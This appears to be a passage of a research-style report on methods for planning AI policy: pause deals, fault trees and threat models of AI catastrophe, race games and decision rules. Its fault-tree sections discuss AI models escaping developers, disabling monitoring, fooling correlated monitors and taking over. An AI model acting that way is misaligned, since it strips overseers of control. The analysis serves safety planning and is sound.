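In the part of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had already brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Sales records would be a poor way to track these chips because the recorded buyer is often not the final owner.

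This doesn't refute the 1.5% estimate, because many of the smuggled chips will have worn out by 2030 and inspectors could find others in large data centres. But the time limit depends heavily on the number of chips. If 500,000 chips would give a secret project a thirtieth of a leading company's computing power, 1.6 million would give it about a ninth. By the same rough calculation, the project would then need about five years instead of 11. The authors answer that a secret project would also struggle to stay hidden for so long, especially as monitoring and lie detectors improve.

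The legal chips create a different problem. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compares them to dry tinder. Under Plan A, countries slow down work on algorithms but keep building data centres, so total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 as without the deal, and about 600 times as fast in 2040, when one that would have taken a year could be over in a day.

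The proposal is to make the growth in computing power reversible. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its computers before its rival could seize them. The destruction would have to be almost complete. If 10% of the computers survived a collapse in 2033, the world would still have about ten times as much computing power as before the deal, and an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take roughly ten weeks.

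*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is the main source of danger, since people might later know much more about alignment. That could well be true by 2040, after years of research by expert-level AI, but the argument is less reassuring for a collapse in 2033, when most of that research would not yet have been done.

### If AI progress is slower

The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly as powerful as the authors expect. Zvi thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, but agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Countries would have restricted a useful technology and given inspectors access to their data centres for little benefit.

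Readers of Astral Codex Ten asked how the best plan would change if progress were slower, and *A short summary of AI 2040* also calls for more discussion of this. Slower progress would relieve two of the three pressures, because a secret project would need longer and the cost of building dangerous AI would fall more gradually. But it might not make treaties last longer. Suppose the two countries sign a deal in 2029, but superintelligence would not have arrived until 2045 even without a deal. With a 5% chance of collapse each year, the deal would have only a 44% chance of still being in force when it was first needed. Slower progress is therefore a reason to sign later, but not to delay the work on verification.

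Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know which of these worlds we live in. He supports defensive technologies such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics because they would be useful either way. He also proposes that both camps agree now on a set of signposts, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a slowdown if enough are reached. People who expect little from AI could accept this because they don't think the signposts will be reached.

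Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since people have passed earlier red lines with little hesitation. A law that took effect automatically would be harder to ignore than an informal promise. The choice of signposts also matters, because unemployment might not reach 25% until it is too late to prevent a loss of control.

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the opposite. The plan's slower pace would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes, but a government that had already agreed to put its new data centres in Mongolia could not easily reverse that decision.

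### Plan S, a full stop

Some critics think Plan A doesn't go far enough. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* argues for stopping now or very soon, because nobody knows at what point further progress becomes dangerous. Plan A requires governments to approach that point, recognise it and stop in time.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He expects people using AI to help with alignment research to reach wrong answers, then push ahead when they should back off. In his view, the best thing Plan A could do is produce evidence alarming enough to make leaders switch to Plan S.

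The authors consider Plan S a serious option but expect that even a well-run version could plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race. They say Plan S is preferable for anyone who thinks a deal would be stable, or that training more capable AI early on would be more dangerous than helpful. The two plans overlap, since Plan A begins with a temporary stop and, in the authors' favourite versions of Plan S, the world eventually resumes development.

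One commenter suggested making a collapse less dangerous by destroying the factories that make advanced chips and the machines those factories need. Rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to negotiate again. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. His main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 chips could have a large advantage if there were very few other computers, though it would matter little in a world full of them. The commenter answered that the project would need replacement chips after about five years and that spies would probably find it.

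Much of the disagreement depends on whether it is wise to keep building data centres during the pause. Larsen argues that it is wise only if secret projects are a serious threat, inspections are reliable, and countries would destroy their computers if the deal failed. All three conditions must hold, so even if each had an independent 80% chance, the combined chance would be only about 51%. A planner who finds that too low should lean towards a version of Plan S, at least until engineers have shown that the inspections and the destruction would work.

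Neither plan can start without a way to find chips and check that nobody is secretly training AI on them. Governments could pay to develop one now, before they decide how long a pause should last.

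## Working backward from a catastrophe

Planners can also start from an outcome they want to avoid and ask what would have to happen first. The result is a threat model, which describes a path to catastrophe. Convergence Analysis takes a list of four kinds of path from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues: people use AI maliciously, companies or countries cut corners in a race, organisations make mistakes, or AI systems get out of control.

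A planner with this list knows which catastrophes to worry about, but she needs to know the causes of each one in more detail to decide where to intervene. Safety engineers have a standard method for finding these causes.

### Fault trees

In fault tree analysis, an engineer writes the failure at the top of a page and lists the events that could directly cause it. She then does the same for each of those events and stops when she reaches causes simple enough to study separately. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls an event "undeveloped" if it is left unexplained because data are missing or the question is outside the study.

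The events join at "and" and "or" gates, which work like the steps in a backcasting tree but have the opposite meaning for the planner. Each "and" adds another chance to stop the outcome she fears, whereas in backcasting it adds something that could go wrong on the way to the outcome she wants.

Organizations may avoid this kind of analysis when they dislike its results. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of a successful mission, so the agency avoided numerical risk analysis until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The American nuclear industry adopted such analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

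Here is a small tree with invented numbers. A catastrophe happens if

- an AI model tries to escape from its developer (A, a 0.2 chance), **and**
- either
  - the monitoring system isn't working (B, 0.3), **or**
  - the emergency shutdown isn't working (C, 0.1).

A minimal cut set is a group of causes that together suffice for the failure, but would not if any one of them were absent. This tree has two, A with B and A with C. All three together would also cause the catastrophe, but that group isn't minimal because either B or C could be left out. AIChE's *Minimal Cut Set Approach*, a glossary entry for chemical engineers, includes human mistakes as well as broken equipment among the possible causes. If a minimal cut set contains only one event, the system has a single point of failure. Here, A belongs to both sets, so preventing escape attempts would block every path in the tree.

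If the three causes are independent, the chance that B or C happens is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 0.37. Multiplying by the 0.2 chance of A gives a 0.074 chance of catastrophe.

### Shared causes

Now suppose that a model tries to escape only after it has learned to disable the monitoring. B then accompanies every A, so the chance of catastrophe equals the chance of A, 0.2, which is almost three times as high as before. The overall chance of B can still be 0.3, if monitoring fails in all of the 20% of cases with an escape attempt and in an eighth of the others. An engineer who measured how often each failure occurred, but not whether they occurred together, would get the same three numbers either way.

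The connection also changes which safeguards are worth paying for.

| Improvement | Risk if causes are independent | Risk if A always brings about B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 20% |
| Halve the chance of an escape attempt | 3.7% | 10% |
| Halve the chance of unrelated monitoring failures | 4.7% | 20% |
| Make the shutdown perfectly reliable | 6% | 20% |

In the last column, a perfect shutdown is useless because nobody notices that it is time to use it.

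Companies can make a similar mistake when they add more safeguards of the same kind. Suppose a company has three monitors that each miss 10% of escape attempts. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attempts will get past all three. But if all three run on the same AI model, and half of each monitor's misses come from a trick that fools that model, about 5% of attempts will get past them, fifty times as many. A fourth monitor of the same kind would barely help. A weaker monitor that works differently could help much more.

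### Trees of AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a takeover by an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. They placed six conditions under "and" gates:

- such an AI is possible;
- people build the AI that starts the process;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- attempts to give it safe goals fail;
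- it doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

A society that reliably prevented any one of these six conditions would prevent this catastrophe. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain. If each condition had a 50% chance and all were independent, the risk would be about 1.6%, but they seem unlikely to be independent. A company in a hurry may neglect both containment and safe goals, so multiplying six separate estimates would probably underestimate the risk.

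Barrett and Baum did not always know which gate to draw. Developers might make an AI's goals safe before it starts improving itself or by training it along the way. Nobody knew whether one of these would be enough or both were necessary, so Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose the first approach has a 30% chance of failing and the second 40%, independently. The chance of ending up with unsafe goals is then 12% if either approach is enough and 58% if both are necessary. More accurate probabilities would not correct a mistake in the tree's structure, and the same is true of computer models of AI progress.

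*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises a broader attempt by Sam Clarke and colleagues, who used published work and conversations with experts to map the main disagreements about AI catastrophe, including how people might build very capable AI, how suddenly it might improve, and whether safety research would help. Convergence Analysis counts 26 parameters in the map, each with smaller ones inside it. A user can enter probabilities and see how changing one part affects the others. A planner can therefore represent a policy as a change to one parameter and trace its effect on the risk of catastrophe, which is harder with written scenarios.

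The project's *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* works back from several catastrophes to their conditions. The table simplifies its logic.

| Catastrophe | Does one group gain decisive power? | Must AI have the wrong goals? | Must society depend on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over for its own ends | Yes | Yes | No |
| People use obedient AI to take over | Yes | No | No |
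| Many AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want | No | Yes | Probably |
| Many AI systems seek influence and together displace people | No | Yes | Probably |
| Competition between people destroys most of what they value | No | No | No |

Giving AI the right goals would block three of these five paths. Stopping any one group from gaining decisive power would block the first two, but the other three can happen only if no group has such power. A law that broke up the leading AI company might therefore reduce one danger and increase another, which a planner who studied only takeovers would miss.

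The team acknowledged that its logic was too black-and-white. It also left out the possibility that people could recover from a temporary loss of control, and worlds in which some AI systems have the right goals and others don't. Convergence Analysis calls the approach fragile because so much of the map has to be right before anyone can rely on the results.

### The 2026 failure-mode analysis

A more recent attempt, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), pays closer attention to recovery. It examines how AI could lead to any of three permanent outcomes: everyone dies, the survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation, or people live on, perhaps comfortably, without any real influence over the future.

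They describe four kinds of path to catastrophe (AI that departs from its developers' intentions, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive pressure) and ask which barriers would have to fail along the way. They call this failure-mode analysis, but they don't follow the engineering procedure of that name, in which analysts score each failure for how often it occurs and how easy it is to detect.

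| Barrier | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Alignment | The AI pursues something its developers did not intend |
| Evaluation | Tests miss a dangerous ability, or managers ignore the results |
| Containment | Operators give the AI broad access because it is convenient |
| Governance | A company sees the danger but expects its rivals to go ahead anyway |
| Intervention | The warning comes too late, or essential services can't run without the AI |
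| Recovery | Too few people, skills or institutions survive to rebuild |

Some paths to catastrophe bypass some barriers. Alignment does not stop a terrorist who gets accurate help from an obedient AI. People could also lose their influence gradually, without any disaster, by handing over decisions to AI until nobody has the skills or authority to take them back. Keeping human experts in practice might help prevent that, but backup power stations would not.

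Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that AI need not be conscious or hostile to cause a catastrophe, and that evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. An AI failure that shut down electricity across several continents would be terrible, but people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. Anyone who predicts extinction must explain what would kill the survivors.

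They therefore separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering from it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the world would recover in 80% of cases. The chance of permanent loss by this route is then 2%. Adding 3% for gradual loss of influence without a catastrophe brings the total chance of permanent loss to 5%. Suppose a new safeguard then prevents half of the recoverable catastrophes but only a quarter of the unrecoverable ones. The total falls to 4.5%, but the recovery rate also falls, to 73%. An official who looked only at the recovery rate would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had made things worse.

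The paper gives no estimate of the overall risk and identifies no level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous. It states that it has not shown that any complete path to a permanent outcome would work. It recommends measuring smaller things, such as how often monitors catch a specified dangerous behaviour while there is still time to respond. Even those results might not apply to more capable systems, and recovery from a local failure is weak evidence about recovery from a global one.

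The paper contains about 150 numbered expressions, but its formulas for the risk along each path don't specify the actual relationships. So a government can't use them to decide whether better testing would prevent more harm than tighter access controls. The six barriers are more useful as a checklist for somebody else's scenario. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, evaluation partly works because the safety team finds evidence against Agent-4, but governance fails when the committee keeps using the AI anyway.

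### Missing branches and interactions

A fault tree covers only the failures its authors thought of. Barrett and Baum deal with this by adding branches labelled "other" throughout their tree. That is honest, but nobody can design a barrier against "other" or look up how often it happens. A low total from a tree is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe. (Simulations have the same trouble with futures that nobody has imagined.)

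A second criticism is that many accidents in complex systems don't begin with a fault. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose work Sienicki and Sienicki draw on, argues that harm can come from interactions between parts that all work as designed.

Suppose electricity companies use AI to cut prices wherever there is spare power, and data centres use AI to move their computing to wherever power is cheap. One evening a region cuts its price, every data centre moves work there within seconds, and the local grid fails. Both kinds of AI did what their owners wanted. An engineer who built a fault tree by listing broken parts and operator errors would probably miss this accident.

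Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. The engineer starts with the condition that must hold, such as demand staying below what the grid can carry, then draws a diagram of everyone and everything that can affect it, including the instructions each gives and the information each receives. For each instruction, the engineer asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon. In this example, the engineer would find that nobody controls the total demand that data centres can move at once. A limit on the speed of such moves could prevent the accident without making any AI more reliable.

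Convergence Analysis reports that safety engineering has moved from chains of cause and effect towards this way of thinking. It suits AI policy well because many of the questions are about what companies tell regulators and whether regulators can act in time. But an engineer can leave a company out of a control diagram as easily as a branch out of a tree. The diagram also doesn't show how likely an accident is, so a minister who can fund only one safeguard would still need some other way to choose.

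Defenders of fault trees can reply that even a partial tree shows where one barrier blocks many paths. In Barrett and Baum's tree, attempts to give AI safe goals can fail in 30 listed ways, and encouraging safety research could reduce the chance of every one. Discovering a thirty-first wouldn't make that research less useful against the first 30. This reply supports using a partial tree to choose a barrier, but not to decide when to stop adding barriers. It also holds only if the barrier doesn't create a new danger, which is a good reason to draw the control diagram as well.

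### Threats and good outcomes

Planners who work from threat models must first decide which threats matter. Convergence Analysis notes that some commonly discussed threats, such as a huge cyberattack or a sudden market crash, would not directly threaten humanity's future. Planners still can't ignore them. AI-generated misinformation might make a society worse at handling a more serious threat, while a limited accident could serve as a warning and leave it better prepared.

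Convergence Analysis thinks theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to design a strategy that reaches one outcome than one that avoids many. That is plausible for a government negotiating a treaty, which has to know what the treaty is for. But work on separate threats reduces risk sooner, while half of a treaty might achieve nothing. If ten independent threats each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 40%, and blocking any five cuts it to 23%.

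Threat models also require less agreement about values. A water company and a hospital can both prepare for an AI cyberattack without agreeing on how much power AI should have in 2040. But measures designed separately may conflict, as with breaking up the leading company, and a planner with a particular end state in mind is more likely to notice the conflict.

A planner can also use threat models to test the end state, by putting the collapse of her own plan at the top of a fault tree. Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection to *AI 2040* has this form. It uses an "and" gate, because the failure requires both that the deal collapses and that the data centres survive.

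## Deducing what rivals will do

A deal such as Plan A's US–China agreement is more likely to collapse if one side would gain by breaking it. To judge whether either side would, a planner could ask people to play the two governments, or she could write down what each government wants and work out its best move. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides rules for the second method.

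### A race with two moves

Backward induction solves a game by starting from the last move. In a hypothetical race between two AI developers, the leader chooses first whether to pause or race, and the follower sees that choice before making its own. The table shows what each outcome is worth, first to the leader and then to the follower.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
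| Leader races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The planner starts with the follower. If the leader has paused, the follower gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing, so it races. If the leader has raced, the follower gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing, so it still races. The leader can predict this, so it expects 0 if it pauses and 1 if it races, and it races too. Both get 1, although both would have got 3 if both had paused.

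Now suppose inspectors can catch a follower that races while the leader is pausing, and a penalty takes 2 off its payoff. The follower now gets only 2 by racing against a pause and 3 by pausing, so it would pause. It would still race against a leader that raced. The leader therefore gets 3 by pausing and 1 by racing. The threat of the penalty is enough to make both sides switch to pausing, so the penalty is never imposed.

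This works because the follower sees what the leader did before choosing. If both had to choose at once, the leader could gain by racing against a follower that paused, so the leader would have to face a penalty too. Even then, each side should pause only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Backward induction also suggests that pauses with a fixed end date are fragile. Suppose two companies with the original payoffs agree to pause for ten months, and each chooses every month whether to keep its word. In the tenth month neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both race. They can foresee this in the ninth month, so they have no reason to hold back then either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first month. If nobody knows when the agreement will end, a company that cheats always risks losing future cooperation.

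### Formal models of AI races

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

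A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success according to the "enmity" between them. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as did a player in Intelligence Rising who cared only about winning.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so the added risk of disaster matters less to it and it cuts its precautions further.

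The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas, for a case in which the largest possible gap in ability is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

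Reducing enmity makes all of these races safer. They are more dangerous when competitors have some information than when they have none, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

The result about information depends on teams choosing their safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time and respond to each other. There, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that revealing rivals' abilities has two opposing effects on the danger, and notes that a team that learns it is far behind may give up. Disclosure therefore seems more likely to help when companies or governments can act on what they learn.

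In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms risk a disaster only while AI is ahead of safety research. Suppose their profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and safety research advances half as fast as AI can. Holding AI to the pace of safety research would then cut their growth to 10%. If the risk is constant, two evenly matched firms do better by holding back when a race carries more than about a 10% yearly risk of disaster. Each must also resist pulling ahead while the other holds back. In the main version of the model, firms always race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, so much depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

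A disaster costs these firms only their own future profits. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this concern by modeling two states for which a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. In the model, racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. To simplify the argument, suppose the rival has paused, racing would guarantee victory unless the AI escaped control, and pausing would bring neither gain nor loss. A state should then pause if it considers a catastrophe more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good (0.85 divided by 0.15).

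In some versions of Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader afraid of catastrophe pauses while a less worried follower races to overtake it. In others, both states would prefer a joint pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other. The researchers point out that equilibrium analysis identifies which outcomes would be stable, not which one the players will reach.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by contrast, assumes that each country cares only about its own AI capability and its rival's. No risk of catastrophe could persuade such a country to pause, so the model's pessimistic conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption.

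The effect of extra competitors also depends on the model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that they make everyone less reckless, the opposite of what the table shows. In Polborn's model, players don't know how much activity would threaten everyone's survival, and the most reckless player determines which levels of activity are stable. The length of the race also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety are bound to win a short race, but in some longer races society would gain from more risk-taking. A government that relied on one of these models to break up a leading AI company could make the race more dangerous if another model were right.

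### Paying people to race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in an AI race. They recruited 338 participants online and had them play in pairs as rival technology companies.

In each round, players chose either Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

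However, players who won or tied could lose all their earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Over an average race, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 points in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Even when both would do better by playing Safe, one may gain by getting ahead. Among four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analysed, the equilibrium at 10% and 60% is for both players to always choose Unsafe. At 90%, both start with Safe and then copy each other, so they stay Safe.

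Real players did not make this switch. Participants in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group, although the experimenters had predicted that higher risk would make people more careful. A separate test of participants' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The paper's title comes from analyses that the experimenters added after these predictions failed. The clearest result was that people tended to copy their opponents. For a player who was level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

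The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis included each player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. In the same estimates, a lead made a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

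The experiment is therefore better evidence that recklessness spreads between rivals than that falling behind causes recklessness. Even so, one player's recklessness may not cause the other's, because earlier rounds influence both players. The setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same race to leading language models and found that their play was more extreme and less varied than people's.

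### Game theorists against role-players

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, compared deduction and simulation on six real disputes in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). The disputes included a nurses' pay claim, a protest by artists who wanted government support and a threatened strike by American football players. All participants received the same descriptions of the disputes, disguised where necessary, and the same lists of possible decisions.

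Green wrote to 558 game theorists, of whom 21 made a total of 99 forecasts. Another 290 people, mostly students, made 207 forecasts using their own judgement. A further 933 people, also mostly students, acted out the disputes in groups. Each group's decision counted as a forecast, which gave 158 forecasts.

Critics suggested that game theory might suit some conflicts better than others. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had chosen to study: a disagreement over one employee's pay grade, a telephone company takeover, and a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over Euphrates water. The table shows the share of correct forecasts, averaged across conflicts.

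| Method | Six conflicts (2002) | Three new conflicts (2005) | Eight combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% | 28% | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 33% | 31% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 39% | 31% |
| Role-playing | 64% | 63% | 62% |

The combined figure for game theorists is lower than the other two because Green left out one of the original six conflicts, a dispute between a drug company's board and its customers. Game theorists had been right about it 84% of the time, against 76% for the role-players, but nobody had played the customers, so it didn't test how opponents interact. On the new conflicts, game theorists were right 75% of the time about the Euphrates and never about the takeover.

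Role-players beat the game theorists on all eight remaining conflicts. Combining forecasts widened the gap. The most common role-play decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was correct in three.

The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong of the race model) defended the 2002 study in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002). He argued that its design, if anything, favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and had a reputation to protect. Game theorists with more experience were no more accurate, and neither were those who spent more time on the problem. But Armstrong was not an independent judge, because he had collected much of the role-playing data and had told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green answered the reviewers' substantive concerns reasonably.

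Another critic, Bolton, objected that people need to know game theory to design a role-play, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). That may be partly true, since somebody has to choose the roles and list the options. But the game theorists received the same roles and options, so the design alone doesn't explain why they did worse.

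More importantly, the game theorists may not have used game theory. Green found no evidence that they built formal models, and they spent only about 40 minutes on each conflict in the first study. He therefore tested the judgement of game theorists more than game theory itself. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green replied to the first round of critics by inviting supporters of game theory to repeat the study. He also argued that if game theory can't forecast, its other uses, such as advising on strategy, may be ill founded.

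In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked naval postgraduates and university students to think about how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, then predict the decision. Doing so did not make their predictions more accurate. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, 60% of their decisions matched the actual ones. The benefit of role-playing seems to come from people reacting to each other, which is a reason for planners to use rival teams instead of having one author imagine every side.

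Planners still can't assume that an AI exercise will predict 62% of decisions correctly. Green's groups acted out ordinary disputes from accurate descriptions, while the designers of a game about AGI have to invent most of its facts. Advanced AI also has few close precedents, so it is hard to forecast from historical comparisons instead. Experts who used close comparisons systematically were right 45% of the time in Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003).

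### What the deduction needs

Backward induction is reliable only if the planner knows the players' payoffs and options and the players reason as she assumes. The two-step race shows what happens when one of these conditions fails.

The penalty of 2 deters the follower because the follower values winning alone at 4, so racing is worth only 2 after the penalty. If the follower secretly values winning alone at 6, racing is still worth 4, which is more than pausing. A leader who trusted the original numbers would pause and end up with 0. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of verified limits on AI, also takes each country's values as given. Real governments have reasons to hide their values, and a new head of government may have different ones.

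An option the planner has overlooked can change the answer just as easily. Suppose the follower can race in secret, with a 30% chance that inspectors catch it. Its expected payoff would be 4 minus 30% of 2, or 3.4, which is more than it would get by pausing. The inspectors would have to catch it more than half the time for the penalty to deter it. *What's wrong with game theory* (2005) argues that this problem is general, because a different assumption about the available strategies leads to a different equilibrium, and few economic situations have a clearly defined set of strategies.

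The players also have to reason as the planner assumes. The mathematical economist Martin Shubik, whom Green quotes, wrote that formal game theory assumes people are fully informed, can calculate accurately with almost no effort, and have clear goals that don't change during the game. In the race with the penalty, a leader unsure whether the follower will respond sensibly should pause if it thinks the chance that the follower will also pause is greater than one in three. If being overtaken is worth −10 to the leader instead of 0, that chance has to be above 85%. A government that considers defeat unbearable may therefore race even when it believes its rival would probably keep the deal.

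Planners can calculate thresholds like these before negotiators settle a treaty's terms. They could then have several groups play the two governments under the draft terms and look for ways to cheat that the calculation left out.

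## Choosing actions that hold up across scenarios

A planner who has written scenarios, played them as games or run them through a computer model still has to decide what to do. She can start by scoring each policy in each scenario. Suppose a government could spend its AI budget on negotiating a treaty, on preparing for emergencies or on some of each. It scores the three policies from 0 to 100 in three possible futures. (The scores are invented.)

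| Policy | Rivals cooperate | Rivals race | AI progress stalls | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: treaty | 90 | 20 | 50 | 53 | 20 | 40 |
| B: emergencies | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| C: some of each | 80 | 50 | 45 | 58 | 45 | 15 |

### Rules for choosing

The easiest step is to drop any policy that is dominated, meaning that another policy does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. The government would drop a policy scoring 55, 60 and 50, for example, because B never scores lower. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus on this step but no consensus on what to do next. None of the three policies in the table dominates another, so the government needs a further rule.

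B is the best choice if the government compares only each policy's worst score, a rule called maximin that the statistician Abraham Wald studied. B is also the best choice if the government gives the three scenarios equal weight and compares average scores.

In 1951 Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book, objected that maximin was too pessimistic and suggested looking at regret instead. Regret is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy available there:

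regret(policy, scenario) = (highest score of any policy in that scenario) − (this policy's score)

If the rivals race, A scores 20 and B scores 60, so A's regret is 40. The minimax regret rule finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy for which it is smallest:

choose the policy that minimises [the maximum, over all scenarios, of regret(policy, scenario)]

C wins under this rule because it is never more than 15 points behind the best choice. B is 30 points behind if the rivals are willing to cooperate.

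A government confident enough to assign unequal probabilities might choose A. If cooperation has a 70% chance and the other futures 15% each, A averages 73.5, C about 70 and B 60.

The government could also satisfice, which means accepting any policy that is good enough. With a floor of 45 in every scenario, B and C pass and A fails. For catastrophic risks, it seems sensible to apply a floor first and then use regret or probabilities to choose among the policies that pass.

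Climate researchers have used minimax regret on a much larger table. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares 100 emissions policies, each the best for a different version of a climate and economic model. The researchers tested every policy in all 100 versions and chose the one with the smallest maximum regret. Allowing for uncertainty about the model favoured faster emissions cuts.

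### Whether robustness smuggles in probabilities

Robust decision making, the RAND method that tests policies in thousands of simulated futures, is often used with a rule called robust satisficing, under which a planner prefers the policy that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) see the rule's main appeal as protection against a wrong guess about probabilities. For example, policy A is the best of the three if cooperation has a 70% chance, but the worst if the true figure is 30% and the other two futures are equally likely.

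Their main worry is that "the widest range" has to be measured somehow. Suppose the government counts the scenarios in which each policy scores at least 50. B passes in three, and A and C in two each. Choosing by this count is the same as choosing the policy most likely to pass if all three scenarios are equally likely. So a planner who turned to robustness because she had no probabilities has assumed equal ones without saying so.

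A planner could instead consider many possible sets of probabilities and count how many of them favor a policy. But she would then have to decide how much weight to give each set, which is as hard as choosing the probabilities in the first place. Savage argued that such weights reduce to a single probability. For example, if she gives equal weight to a 20% and a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, she is in effect assuming a 35% chance.

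Mogensen and Thorstad offer her a possible reply, which is that the weights would be probabilities only if exactly one of the sets were correct. Some philosophers think vague evidence calls for an equally vague range of probabilities, none of which is the correct one. The weights would then measure only how much of the range supports a policy. But Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure this will persuade people, partly because advocates of robust methods often call the probabilities "unknown", as if a correct one existed. The reply also doesn't help a planner who counts scenarios, since exactly one future will come about.

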